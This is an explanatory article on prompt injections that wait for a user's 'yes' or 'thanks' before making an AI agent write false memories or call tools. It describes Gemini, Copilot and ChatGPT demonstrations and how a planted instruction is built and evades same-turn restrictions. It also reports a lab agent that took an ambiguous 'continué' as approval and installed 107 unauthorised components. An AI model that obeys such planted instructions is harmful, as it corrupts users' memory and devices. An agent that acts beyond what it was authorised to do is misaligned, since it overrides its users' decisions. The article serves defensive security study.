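# Prompt injections that wait for the user's "yes" before writing to an AI agent's memory

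## How an agent reads documents, asks questions and saves memories

A user gives an AI assistant a document and asks for a summary. The summary ends with a harmless question, and the user answers "yes". The assistant then saves a false memory about the user, because someone had put an instruction in the document to save it after the user answered "yes".

Security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this attack on Google's Gemini assistant in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) later placed the attack in a six-part taxonomy and measured it on two other agents. Understanding either work requires some knowledge of how agents handle text and memory.

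An AI agent is a language model together with a program that lets it act. The model only produces text. Some of it is a reply for the user, and some consists of tool calls, which are structured requests that the program carries out, such as fetching a web page or saving a memory. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does and says in response, so it can contain several tool calls as well as the visible reply. In the attack above, the agent gives the summary in the first turn. The user's "yes" starts a second turn, in which the agent makes a tool call that saves the false memory.

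### One sequence of text

A language model has no running record of the conversation, so the program assembles the context, which is all the text the model works from, before each output. The context consists of the developer's system instructions, the user's messages, the model's own replies, content from documents or web pages, and any memories the program has loaded. When the user types "yes", that word comes at the end of a long context that includes the summary from the previous turn and often the document as well.

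The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Programs mark where a user message ends and a retrieved page begins, and developers train models to give the marked parts different weight. But the marks are also tokens in that sequence, and training does not guarantee that the model will treat the parts differently. With a database, a programmer can send the command and the customer's data separately, so that a name typed into a web form cannot run as a command whatever it contains. Language models have no enforced separation of this kind, so a sentence in a retrieved page that looks like an instruction can have the effect of one. Dash and colleagues call this weakness "instruction-data boundary blindness". They also list a related weakness, source attribution failure, in which the model cannot reliably determine which source a passage came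 from when text from several sources shares one context.

Indirect prompt injection exploits both. In this attack, someone other than the user places instructions in content the agent will read. Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, an earlier post by Rehberger, describes the simplest case. An attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to call an external tool, the user asks the model to analyse the email, and the model calls the tool. Rehberger classes this as a confused deputy problem, the computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. In his example, the attacker has no access to the user's tools and reaches them through the agent, which reads the email.

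### What long-term memory adds

An injection of this kind normally affects the agent only while its text is in the context. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the company Conscia, says that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, whereas an entry that an attacker gets into memory may resurface weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. Memory poisoning means causing an agent to store an entry that serves an attacker. It takes only one successful memory write, which is the saving of an entry to a store that the agent consults in later sessions.

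Dash and colleagues describe an agent's memory system as a triple, M = (S, W, R):

- S is the store, the collection of saved entries that persists from one session to the next.
- W is the write function. It maps a context to an update of the store.
- R is the retrieval function. It maps a query to a subset of the stored entries.

Suppose S holds one true entry, that the user is a vegetarian. The user asks for a summary of a hotel brochure that contains an injected instruction, and W adds a second entry, that the user always books with a certain hotel chain. Three weeks later, the user asks for help with a trip. R returns both entries, the program loads them into the new context, and the agent recommends the chain. The brochure is no longer in the context, and the entry looks like any other fact about the user.

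W takes the entire context as input, but S keeps only the result. Nothing in the triple records an entry's provenance, meaning which source it came from, and according to Dash and colleagues, current systems have no robust mechanism for tracking it. They also typically have no validation step between the model's decision to write and the store. False entries therefore have the same standing in S as true ones.

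Agents differ considerably in how they retrieve saved memories, which affects how much harm a bad entry can do. Dash and colleagues tested two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a poisoned entry is in the model's context even when it is unrelated to the user's question. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent calls a search tool, so the same entry may go unused for a long time.

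The entries can include more than facts about the user. Dash and colleagues distinguish factual memory (preferences, policies, domain knowledge) from experience memory, which records past actions and their outcomes, and procedural memory, which stores steps for the agent to follow in similar tasks. They regard procedural memory as the higher-impact target because its entries directly govern what the agent does. A false step in a stored procedure can do more harm than a false nickname because the agent repeats it with every matching task.

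In the threat model, the attacker cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt or send messages as the user, and does not know which model is running. The attacker can only put text where the agent will come across it, such as in a web page, a document, an email or a tool's output. Using only this text, the attacker must trigger a write to memory, control what it says, and have the entry retrieved in a later session so that it affects the agent's behaviour. Because the attacker cannot send an approval as the user, the injection waits for the user's own "yes".

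### Direct and inferred writes

An entry can reach the store in two ways. In a direct write, an explicit instruction to save something determines both that a write happens and what it contains. In an inferred write, a model's own judgement, or a summarising step, determines what to keep. Dash and colleagues divide these further into four channels:

- C1, explicit instruction. Some text in the context instructs the agent to remember a specific thing, and the agent stores it as given. This is the only direct channel.
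- C2, system prompt. The developer has written a standing policy into the system instructions, often a vague one such as saving relevant or important information, and the model judges incoming content against it.
- C3, compaction. When the context grows too long or the session ends, the agent condenses the history and saves the result.
- C4, experience to procedure. After finishing a task, the agent turns what it did into a reusable skill.

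Each channel has a trigger and a decision function, which takes the context and returns 1 (write to memory) or 0 (do not write). The function for channel C1 returns 1 when it detects an explicit instruction to save.

The attack that waits for a "yes", which Dash and colleagues call conditional command insertion, writes directly to memory through C1. A user's typed request to remember a birthday uses the same channel. The channel is hard to defend because closing it would remove a feature people want. The decision function takes the context as input, not just the user's message, so an instruction from a document can satisfy it just as one from the user can.

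Dash and colleagues' classification seems too narrow on one point. They link source attribution failure only to inferred channels (C2 and C3), and explain the conditional attack by boundary blindness, the shared context and the missing validation step. But an agent that acts on a stranger's instruction as though the user had endorsed it has surely mistaken the instruction's source too.

### How current products save memories

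ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, the four assistants that most people are likely to come across, can all save a memory when the user asks in the chat. This is described in OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Microsoft's help page for managing Copilot's memory.

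All four now also infer memories, mostly without asking. ChatGPT began in April 2024 with only saved memories, which the model wrote during the conversation in response to strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company added a background process in April 2025 that curates memories from the chat history. In 2026 it began to roll out a memory system built on that process, though some users can go back to the older list of saved memories. Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it now adds topics to its memory during the chat, without the user having to ask. Enterprise plans still use the older version, which updates its summary every 24 hours.

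The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports that Gemini learns from past chats by default, though users can turn this off. Microsoft (2025) announced in a notice to administrators that Copilot would use chat history for personalisation. In September 2026, it rescheduled general release for mid-September to late October 2026.

What the user sees of all this differs from product to product.

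| Assistant | Question before a save | Notice at the save | Sign that a reply drew on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None described | None described | "Sources" may appear below the reply |
| Gemini | None described | An indicator with a link to the saved entries, in Rehberger's test | Usually "Your saved info" among the sources |
| Claude | None described | Only for sensitive topics, after the user has opted in to saving them | Citations when a reply refers to past chats |
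| Copilot | Microsoft's pages disagree | "Memory updated" after an explicit request | None described |

"None described" may look like stronger evidence than it is, because help pages describe intended behaviour and leave things out. For example, Google's page on saved info doesn't mention a notice at the moment of saving, but Embrace The Red reports a clear one. That notice appeared with the tool call, too late to prevent the write but early enough for an attentive user to delete the entry.

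Claude's notice for sensitive topics is the most specific of these arrangements. By default, Claude does not store information about topics such as health, religion or politics. If a user turns that category on, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something in it. Older versions of the mobile app cannot show the notice, so Anthropic has Claude skip the save there. Anthropic does not describe making saves depend on the user being able to see them for the everyday topics that make up the rest of memory, such as the people in a user's life or the state of a project.

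Copilot is the only assistant whose maker describes a question before the save, and Microsoft's descriptions are inconsistent. On its page about managing Copilot's memory, Microsoft writes that Copilot asks whether the user would like to save information that seems important. In *Personalize what Microsoft 365 Copilot remembers*, last updated in February 2026, Microsoft writes that Copilot "automatically saves key information" from conversations. Perhaps the two pages describe different versions of the product, or one of them is out of date. According to Microsoft's guidance for administrators, memory actions generate no audit log entries in Purview, its compliance product, so the logs would be little help to someone who wanted to check afterwards. The same guidance states that administrators cannot restrict what kind of information goes into memory.

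When a product infers memories silently, content that meets the product's criteria for saving may enter memory through C2 or C3 without a "yes" from the user, so an attacker has no approval to fake. A confirmation step that covers only explicit saves would not affect those channels. OpenAI lists content from connected apps such as Gmail among the things ChatGPT's memory can draw on, depending on plan and region, and strangers can put text in a mailbox by sending an email. This connection alone does not show that ChatGPT would store a memory from a hostile email.

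For explicit saves, the form of the confirmation determines whether the model has to interpret the user's answer. Microsoft does not specify whether a Copilot user answers by typing or by pressing a button. In an in-chat confirmation, the model asks a question in the conversation and the user replies in free text, which the model interprets as one more message in its context. In a separate confirmation dialog, the program asks for approval outside the conversation and the user answers with a control such as a button, so the answer goes straight to the program.

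## How the write is postponed to the user's next message

The delay in this attack gets around a defence that Gemini had before it could save memories. Rehberger came across the defence in November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard, and a post on Embrace The Red described it the following year. He was testing which of the assistant's tools, which Google called Extensions, an injection could trigger. An injection in an image could make the assistant search for flights, hotels or YouTube videos, and in one test the assistant called four Extensions in a single turn. But it did not call the Workspace Extension, which gives access to the user's emails and documents.

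Rehberger concluded that Gemini was deliberately prevented from calling the Workspace Extension in the same turn that untrusted data entered the context. He inferred this from Gemini's behaviour, so the exact rule is uncertain, but its purpose is clear. Unlike a flight search, which returns public information, a Workspace search brings private documents into a context that already contains an attacker's text, and the attacker may then find a way to extract them. Google had already closed one such route, in which the assistant's reply displayed an image from an outside server and the request for the image carried private data. According to Rehberger, other vendors had not yet adopted a similar restriction.

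### Why a one-turn rule leaves a gap

The rule applies to the turn in which untrusted data arrives, but the data stays in the context after that turn ends. Number the turns of a conversation 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let u(t) = 1 if untrusted data enters the context in turn t, and u(t) = 0 if none does. The rule that Rehberger describes is then:

Block the Workspace tool in turn t if u(t) = 1.

But an attacker's instruction can affect the model's output in turn t if u(s) = 1 for any turn s ≤ t. Suppose a user asks about an email in turn 1 and types a short follow-up in turn 2, so u(1) = 1 and u(2) = 0. The rule allows the tool in turn 2, even though the email is still in the context.

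A stricter rule would block the tool for the rest of the conversation, but that would interfere with ordinary work. For example, someone who has just read an email about a meeting may want the assistant to find the minutes next. Each new turn also begins with a message the user typed, so it is natural to treat it as a new request. Embrace The Red does not give Google's reasons for limiting the block to one turn, but a careful designer could have chosen the same limit.

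Rehberger tested the gap with an email that told Gemini to wait for the user's next request, then search the user's Google Drive for a document about cats and print it in full. The email also had Gemini include this instruction in its answer. In the first turn, Gemini retrieved the email and answered. When the user made another request, Gemini called the Workspace Extension and brought the cat document into the conversation.

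Rehberger tested whether planted trigger commands, an idea he did not claim to have invented, could lead Gemini to make a tool call that the user had not knowingly authorised, using a tool it would not have called a turn earlier. He reported the result to Google that November, and Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. He considered the impact limited at the time because Google had closed the image route for stealing data, but wrote that it would be high if another such route turned up or if Google added an Extension that could write. In the autumn of 2024, he tested Gemini's memory tool, which can write.

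### The three parts of a planted instruction

The planted instruction in the memory attack contains a condition on the user's next reply, a memory write to perform if the reply meets that condition, and a closing question that invites the reply.

The condition delays the write until after the turn in which the agent reads the document. Without it, the text would be an ordinary injected command to save something, which Dash and colleagues classify separately as explicit command insertion. An agent with a same-turn restriction on its memory tool should not carry out such a command. The condition gets around this restriction because the agent doesn't try to save anything in the first turn.

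Only certain short replies meet the condition in the memory attack, whereas any new request met it in the email test. The attacker has to guess what the user will type, so Dash and colleagues define the trigger as a common affirmative response that the user is likely to give naturally. This attack is less certain to work because if the user types something else or closes the chat, the condition is not met and the agent should save nothing.

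The injected instruction specifies the action, saving a memory, and the content of the entry, which doesn't have to relate to the document's subject. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a document contains an instruction to record, after an affirmative reply, that the user has a 90-day exemption from two-factor authentication (a second check after the password, such as a code sent to a phone). The agent summarises the policy in the document and asks the user a question. When the user says yes, the agent stores the exemption, though the user may have meant only to answer a question about the policy.

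The closing question makes a suitable reply more likely. A user who has received a summary may have nothing more to say, and the attack fails if the conversation stops there. A question gives the user a reason to reply, and a yes-or-no question usually gets a short answer. It also looks normal, since assistants often end with an offer to continue. For each of their generated test cases, Dash and colleagues fixed a trigger phrase and had a language model write an agent question that a user would naturally answer with that phrase.

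The user sees a harmless question, such as whether they would like more information. Answering "yes" also meets the condition in the agent's context for writing to memory, but the user may be aware only of having answered the question.

### Why the instruction appears in the summary

In both of Rehberger's demonstrations, Gemini repeated the planted instruction in its reply, where the user could have read it. It seems strange that an attacker would want this.

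In the memory attack, the injection at the top of the document first told Gemini to include the conditional instruction, followed by the question, at the end of its summary. Gemini could do this in the first turn because writing a summary requires no sensitive tool. The attacker therefore controlled some of Gemini's text in the first turn and a tool call in the second.

Once the instruction is part of the reply, it is in the conversation history, so it will be in the context for the next turn even if the program no longer supplies the document. The instruction came before a long text about another subject in the document, but it comes near the end of the reply, shortly before the user's "yes". It is also now in a message marked as the model's own, which may make it harder to recognise as a stranger's text.

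According to *Delayed Tool Invocation*, an online reference page about Rehberger's technique, he also thinks that repetition increases the model's attention to the instruction. He linked this to a 2026 Google paper, which found that repeating a prompt improved the results of models that do not reason step by step before answering. His explanation is a hypothesis based on how the assistants behaved. He had no access to their source code, and the page doesn't include success counts with and without repetition.

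The instruction probably doesn't need to be repeated. In the example with the authentication exemption, Dash and colleagues describe a summary and a question but no repeated instruction. If the document remains in the context, the condition is still there on the next turn.

The drawback of repetition for the attacker is that an attentive user may notice the instruction and not reply. Rehberger describes the attack as partly social engineering because it depends on getting the user to continue the conversation. In Embrace The Red's account of the memory attack, he expects such instructions to become harder to spot as models handle longer contexts and produce longer replies. That is plausible, but his demonstrations can't show how many users would miss the instruction, because he already knew it was there.

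### The Gemini memory attack, turn by turn

In the autumn of 2024, Rehberger tested Gemini's memory feature, which was then available only to Gemini Advanced subscribers. The same restriction appeared to cover the memory tool, which Gemini generally did not call while processing untrusted data. He then put the injection at the beginning of an otherwise harmless document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarise it.

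| Step | What the user sees | What the context contains | Memory tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 1: the user uploads the document and asks for a summary | A normal summary, then the planted instruction, then an offer to tell the user more about Einstein | The request, the document with its injection, and Gemini's reply once it is written | Not called |
| Turn 2: the user answers "yes" | An indicator that Gemini has used the memory tool, with a link to the saved entries | The conversation from turn 1, including the planted instruction, followed by "yes" | Called, with the attacker's entries |
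| Afterwards: the user asks about their age | An answer based on the false entry | The question and the saved entries | No new write needed |

Untrusted data enters the context in turn 1, so the restriction applies, but Gemini makes no memory call for it to block. The user's message in turn 2 is one word and brings in no new document, so the restriction no longer applies. Gemini then calls the memory tool as though the user had just asked it to save something.

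The deliberately silly false entries recorded that the user was nicknamed Wunderwuzzi, was 102 years old, liked ice cream and cookies, and believed the earth is flat. Rehberger later found them on the page where Gemini lists what it has saved. That list is better evidence of a write than Gemini's answer about the user's age, because it exists outside the conversation. Embrace The Red does not specify whether he asked about his age in a new chat. If he asked in the old one, Gemini could have taken the answer from the planted instruction, which was still in the context.

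The trigger replies were "yes", "sure" and "no", so a user who turned down the offer of more about Einstein would also have met the condition. The reply only had to match a word in the planted instruction, and both obvious answers to the question would have done so. A filter that checked whether the user had said something positive would not have been enough.

Embrace The Red describes a run with "yes" but does not report one with "no". A model might be less ready to save a memory after a refusal, even when an instruction in its context says to treat the refusal as a trigger. The demonstration shows that the write worked after "yes" and that the attacker could list other triggers, but not that all three worked equally well.

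Rehberger reported the memory attack to Google in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique. Google therefore still had not closed the gap he had found with a document-reading tool when it added a tool for saving memories.

### "Thanks" as a trigger for other tools

An injection that waits for the user's next reply can trigger any of the agent's tools, not just the one for memory. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) demonstrated this in *Invitation Is All You Need!* with attacks on the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. Many of the attacks started with a calendar invitation with an injection in its title. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the title and the instruction entered its context.

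In two of the demonstrations, the planted instruction listed "thank you", "thanks", "sure" and "great" as triggers. When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the events, Gemini opened the windows of the user's apartment or turned on the boiler. In others, when the user said thanks, Gemini on an Android phone opened a web page on the attacker's server, or started Zoom and streamed video of the user into the attacker's meeting. Almost any English reply would trigger another planted instruction, which was to delete a calendar event.

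People often thank an assistant that has just read out their appointments, so this attack doesn't need a closing question like the one about Einstein that prompted the user's reply in the memory attack. "Thanks" is even further from an approval than "yes", because the user is acknowledging something the assistant has already done.

These attacks also got past a second kind of defence. As Nassi and colleagues explain, the Gemini assistants consist of a central model, the orchestrator, and specialised agents for services such as Calendar and Google Home. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and each agent's context is private, so an injection that reaches the calendar agent should be unable to start the Google Home agent. But the calendar agent passed its output, including the invitation's title, to the orchestrator. The instruction planted in the title then stayed in the orchestrator's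 context until the user's next message, when the orchestrator called the Google Home agent.

The summary has a similar role in Rehberger's attack. In both cases, the system limits what can happen while an agent is reading untrusted text, but the text gets into an output that the system keeps using. Isolating an agent's context helps little if the agent's output can carry an instruction out of it.

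Nassi and colleagues list long-term memory poisoning among their five classes of threat, but they did not run a memory attack, citing Rehberger's demonstration as sufficient. Their work is good independent evidence that a delayed instruction could make Gemini call a tool, but it does not replicate the write to memory.

The researchers also scored the possible harm. They rated false information in memory as minor, with mainly psychological effects, and opening the windows as critical, because someone could photograph the user at home. The harm from one "thanks" therefore depends heavily on which tool it triggers. The scores are the researchers' own judgements and apply to private individuals, not companies. A false entry about who is exempt from a security check could do more damage than a false age.

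The researchers ran all the experiments on their own accounts and published videos of the attacks. The videos show that the attacks were possible on working products in early 2025, but not how often they would succeed. The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google responded with several defences, including more user confirmations for sensitive actions.

### Reports from March 2026

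Rehberger returned to the technique in a talk on 4 March 2026 at [un]prompted, an AI security conference. Handelman (2026), in *[un]prompted 2026*, reposted the recording. The abstract in Thinkst's *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026) previews attacks that use delayed tool invocation to get past existing mitigations. It names Gemini and Copilot as targets, but not ChatGPT.

*Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), a summary based on an attendee's copy of the transcript, describes the ChatGPT case. Rehberger reportedly used a document to make ChatGPT change a personalisation option to "quirky". According to the related reference page, *Delayed Tool Invocation*, ChatGPT summarised the document first and made the change after the user replied "yes" or continued the conversation in any other way. OpenAI reportedly treated the case as a problem with the model's guardrails, not a security vulnerability.

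Like a memory entry, a personalisation option can affect later conversations. According to the reference page, Rehberger noted that ChatGPT did not appear to have Google's same-turn restriction. If so, the attack did not need the delay to bypass such a restriction. The delay may have helped by placing the tool call directly after a reply from the user, as if the user had asked for the change. But if any continuation worked as well as "yes", the wording of the reply can't have mattered much.

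These secondary accounts need some caution. Rehberger published delayed tool invocation in 2024 and used the name in the title of his February 2025 post, but the reference page says he named and disclosed it at the 2026 talk. The accounts also differ on which demonstrations he gave, as the talk summary lists a delayed memory write in Microsoft Copilot, while the reference page omits it and lists the Gemini memory attack.

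The Copilot case seems to be the closer parallel to Gemini. According to *Your Agent Works for Me Now*, Rehberger had Microsoft's enterprise Copilot summarise a file, and Copilot saved two memories. One gave his age as 102, and the other was a standing instruction to run a simulator of the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer. Microsoft had reportedly fixed the problem the previous December. If the account is accurate, delayed writes have reached the long-term memory of products from at least two companies.

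The summary also describes a new attack on Google Home that worked despite Google's response to the calendar invitations. A speaker in the room announced that Rehberger was there and that nobody should trust AI. Yet when someone in the audience asked whether the approach was fundamentally flawed, Rehberger reportedly defended Google's restriction as a step in the right direction. He saw the bypass as a problem with the platform's architecture.

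### Names for the technique

Researchers and MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques, classify the delay under different names, which cover overlapping but not identical sets of attacks.

| Name | What sets off the instruction | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed tool invocation (Rehberger) | A chosen trigger action by the user in a later turn | A call to any tool |
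| Conditional command insertion (Dash and colleagues) | A common affirmative reply | A write to memory |
| Delay Execution of LLM Instructions (MITRE) | A future event, such as a keyword or the next interaction | Any instruction the attacker chose |

Conditional command insertion is the narrowest of these and the closest match for a memory write that follows a "yes". Taken literally, that description excludes a write that follows a "no", although the mechanism is the same. It also excludes the attack that opened windows after a "thanks", because that attack wrote nothing to memory. A better definition would require a likely reply, not necessarily an affirmative one.

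The definition in MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions* covers all of these cases. It gives two purposes for the delay, evading detection and bypassing controls, and specifically describes controls that block tools during a turn with untrusted data in the context. Dash and colleagues' definition does not mention such controls, so an agent without them can still be open to conditional command insertion, as the ChatGPT case also suggests.

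MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has listed the technique as AML.T0094 since November 2025. The entry's maturity level is "Demonstrated", while some other techniques are rated "Realized", so MITRE had apparently seen demonstrations of the delay but no confirmed use by criminals. PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, which presents the ATLAS case study of Rehberger's email test, accordingly labels the test an exercise.

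PromptRiskDB links no mitigations to AML.T0094, but one of MITRE's general recommendations fits it well. MITRE advises developers to consider blocking automatic tool calls, or requiring the user's confirmation, once untrusted data enters the context. This advice is not limited to the turn in which the data enters. It applies in turn t if u(s) = 1 for any turn s ≤ t, so it would still apply when the user types "yes".

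## Why the agent takes "yes" as permission

The meaning of "yes" depends on the question it answers, and in ordinary conversation both sides usually know which question that is. In the attack on Gemini's memory, the user answers the question they noticed, the offer about Einstein, while Gemini responds to the whole context, including the planted instruction.

The reply fits both, so Gemini could tell the user more about Einstein and save the memories in the same turn. Each step would look like a response to what the user typed.

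### Misread consent, or a rule with a cue

The agent may misread consent, treating the planted instruction as an open proposal and the user's "yes" as accepting it. Embrace The Red describes the write to Gemini's memory this way, saying the model wrongly concludes that the user wants the tool call. Alternatively, the agent may follow the planted instruction as a rule, with the user's "yes" as the trigger, and make no judgement about permission.

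The triggers in other demonstrations fit the second explanation better. "Thanks" was enough in the calendar attacks, and any continuation of the conversation was reportedly enough in the ChatGPT case. But none of these demonstrations shows which explanation is right. A test could use one document and compare how often the agent saves the entry after "yes", after "no" and after an unrelated request. Similar rates would suggest that the agent is following the document's rule, while a much higher rate after "yes" would suggest that it is misreading consent. The difference matters for defence because an agent that interprets replies more carefully may still follow an attacker's rule.

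Agents can misread consent even without an attacker. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes an incident at a university lab involving an agent that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with unrestricted command-line access. The lead researcher had decided against installing a software tool, and a second agent had relayed the decision. Six hours later, the researcher forwarded an article about the tool for discussion. The first agent presented the tool as the solution to a problem in the lab's system, and the researcher replied "continué", which he habitually used to mean "keep talking". The agent announced that it would install the tool with his approval and began in the same turn. Within twelve minutes, it had installed 107 unauthorised components, overwritten a registry and tried to run a command that required administrator rights.

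This is a single case with several possible causes. The agent had itself recommended the tool that day, and its instructions were to ask when uncertain and to be resourceful before asking. It later said it had misread "continue", but Cuadros and Maiga sensibly treat its explanations as self-reports, not as evidence of what happened inside the model. They conclude that ambiguous conversational cues are not enough to authorise consequential actions.

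An agent could avoid such mistakes by asking what the user meant, but current agents don't do so reliably. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, includes five cases of ambiguous or contradictory requests, such as an instruction to "clear" notifications, which might mean archiving or deleting them. No model pointed out the ambiguity to the user in any of them, and some did no harm only because they happened to choose the safer reading. A bare "yes" leaves out what the user is accepting, and *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) notes that models frequently fail to follow a user's intent when an instruction depends on omitted words or earlier turns.

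### What real approval requires

A user has approved a memory write only if they saw that the agent proposed to save something, saw what the entry would say, and were replying to that proposal. If they agree to "save this" without seeing the entry, they don't know what will be saved. A "yes" to a different question doesn't approve the write, even if the user has seen the entry.

In the Gemini demonstration, Gemini repeated the planted instruction in its summary, so the user could see the action and its content. But the instruction appeared as a stray sentence, and nothing marked it as a request for approval. The user was replying to the offer about Einstein, so even someone who had read the whole summary and misunderstood the odd sentence would not have approved the memory write by saying yes.

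| Exchange | Did the user see the action? | Did the user see its content? | Was the reply to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks an assistant to remember a birthday | Yes | Yes | The request is itself the approval |
| Gemini and the Einstein document | On screen, but not as a proposal | On screen, in the same sentence | No, it answered the offer about Einstein |
| The two-factor exemption described by Dash and colleagues | No sign of it in the summary as described | No sign of it in the summary as described | No, it answered a question about the policy |
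| "Continué" at the university lab | As a recommended tool, not a pending installation | Not reported | Unclear |

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a stricter criterion for approvals in general. Under this criterion, an approval protects an action only if an attacker who has compromised the agent cannot produce the approval, and only if the approval is tied to the exact action that runs. The second condition comes from European payment rules, which tie the code a payer enters to the amount and payee shown on the screen, so changing either makes the code invalid. The equivalent for memory would tie the approval to the text of the entry.

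They define Reach(A) as everything that the agent A controls, including every surface it reads or writes, and Δ as a full description of one action. Three of the weaknesses they define apply to a "yes" in a chat:

- An approval is answerable if the channel for the response overlaps with Reach(A). The chat with the user is part of Reach(A).
- It is overlayable if an attacker can influence what the user sees by some route other than the action itself, outside an area marked as untrusted. In the Gemini attack, the document supplied the closing question.
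- It is substitutable if a response given for Δ allows a different action Δ′ to run. The user's "yes" was for more about Einstein, and the action that ran was a memory write.

This threat model assumes a fully hostile agent, which could answer its own question. The delayed attack doesn't need an agent that hostile, because a real user types the reply. The attack fails the second half of the criterion even if nobody forges anything.

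A real reply also makes the write look legitimate afterwards, because Gemini would not have saved the entries without the user's "yes". The reply helped cause the write without authorising it. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) distinguishes authorisation, which concerns which source is entitled to direct an action, from causal sensitivity, which concerns which change in the context alters the response.

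*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires every action by an agent to be causally attributable to an instruction from an authenticated user, and not to injected content. Gemini's memory write fails a strict reading of this requirement, because the only instruction in the user's message was to say more about Einstein. A looser reading might allow the write, because an authenticated user sent the message that triggered it. A log that records who spoke last before each tool call would not show whether the user had asked for that call.

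A single "yes" is also a poor answer to a message with several parts. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within what users have allowed, uses a language model to play the user. The model is told that the agent's message may combine several matters, and that it should address each one and briefly refuse whatever the user has not authorised. Real users often reply less carefully, and they can't refuse a part they haven't noticed.

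### Text without a reliable source

The agent could still avoid the error if it recognised that a stranger wrote the planted instruction. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell measured models' internal activity to study how models tell sources apart.

The markers in a context assign each part a role, such as user, tool output or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of web text in five different role markers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict which marker surrounded a passage. Since the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. When they marked real users' messages as tool output, the probe still gave the user role a probability of 76–88% and the tool role less than 20% across four models, which shows that the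 style of the text influenced the models' representation of it much more than the marker did.

They also tested whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. They had an agent summarise web pages that contained a command to upload a secret file, keeping the command the same but varying the wording around it. In 1,000 attempts, the agent carried out the command 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most strongly.

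This weak attribution probably contributes to the delayed attack, but nobody appears to have tested that. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the command called for immediate action. A planted instruction that refers to "the user" in the third person doesn't sound much like the user's own message, so a model might not treat it as one. The result shows that role markers are weak evidence of source for these models, but not which source they would attribute a conditional instruction to.

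Explicit warnings don't solve the problem either. For email, Slack and web pages, Dash and colleagues labelled the poisoned text as external data and instructed the agents to treat it as untrusted. Across the whole benchmark, conditional commands still often led to memory writes.

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system instructions above the user's messages and the user's messages above tool output. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), earlier experiments found such hierarchies unreliable because models responded more to social cues, such as authority and expertise, than to formal priority. Ye and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged.

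Even a reliable instruction hierarchy might not settle this case. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) defines the hierarchy as determining which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. The user who says "yes" to Einstein has said nothing about memory, so there is no conflict for the user's higher priority to resolve. The agent needs a separate rule never to follow instructions found in a document, including instructions about what to do later. Existing tests also provide little evidence about this situation. *IH-Benchmark* notes that IHEval, an earlier test that covers conversation history and tool outputs, supplies the tool calls in advance. The delayed attack, however, depends on the model itself deciding to call a tool.

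A developer might have a second model judge whether a save was authorised. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that when system and user instructions conflicted, models acting as judges tended to prefer responses that followed the user. On one group of these items, most did significantly worse than random guessing. Such a judge might too readily accept a write that seems to follow a user's "yes", though the benchmark did not test memory writes.

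*TrustMI* (2026) offers more direct evidence that reliance on a source affects whether an attack works. It adjusted the internal activity of six models so they relied less on particular parts of the context, then tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with malicious instructions in tool outputs. Lowering reliance on both the user's messages and the tool outputs reduced attack success in all six. Lowering it for the user's messages alone did not, and for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, success rose from 14.3% to 21.2%. This may be because a model that relies less on the user's messages relies more on the tool outputs. If the same holds for delayed writes, making an agent rely less on every "yes" would be the wrong remedy.

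Asking the agent whether the document influenced its decision to save could prompt a closer look at an entry, but the answer is too unreliable a basis for deciding whether to keep it. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), models without special training answered questions of this kind about tool outputs with a balanced accuracy of about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. One model acknowledged the influence in 94% of the cases where a tool output had changed its answer, but also claimed an influence in 49% of the cases where there was none.

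### When the planted text becomes the agent's own words

The copy of the planted instruction in Gemini's reply raises a different problem from the one Ye and colleagues measured. Its role marker correctly labels it as the assistant's text, because the assistant did produce it. Even a perfect reading of every marker would therefore not reveal that the words originally came from a stranger. That information would be preserved only if a record of the text's source were carried into the reply with it.

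Models may also give their own earlier words more weight. *Who Flips?* (2026) presented seven models with arguments against answers they had given, either attributing the argument to the model's own earlier output or giving no source. On average, models were 7.1 percentage points more likely to change their answer when the argument was attributed to them. The effect was in the same direction for all seven, but less than one point for two of them.

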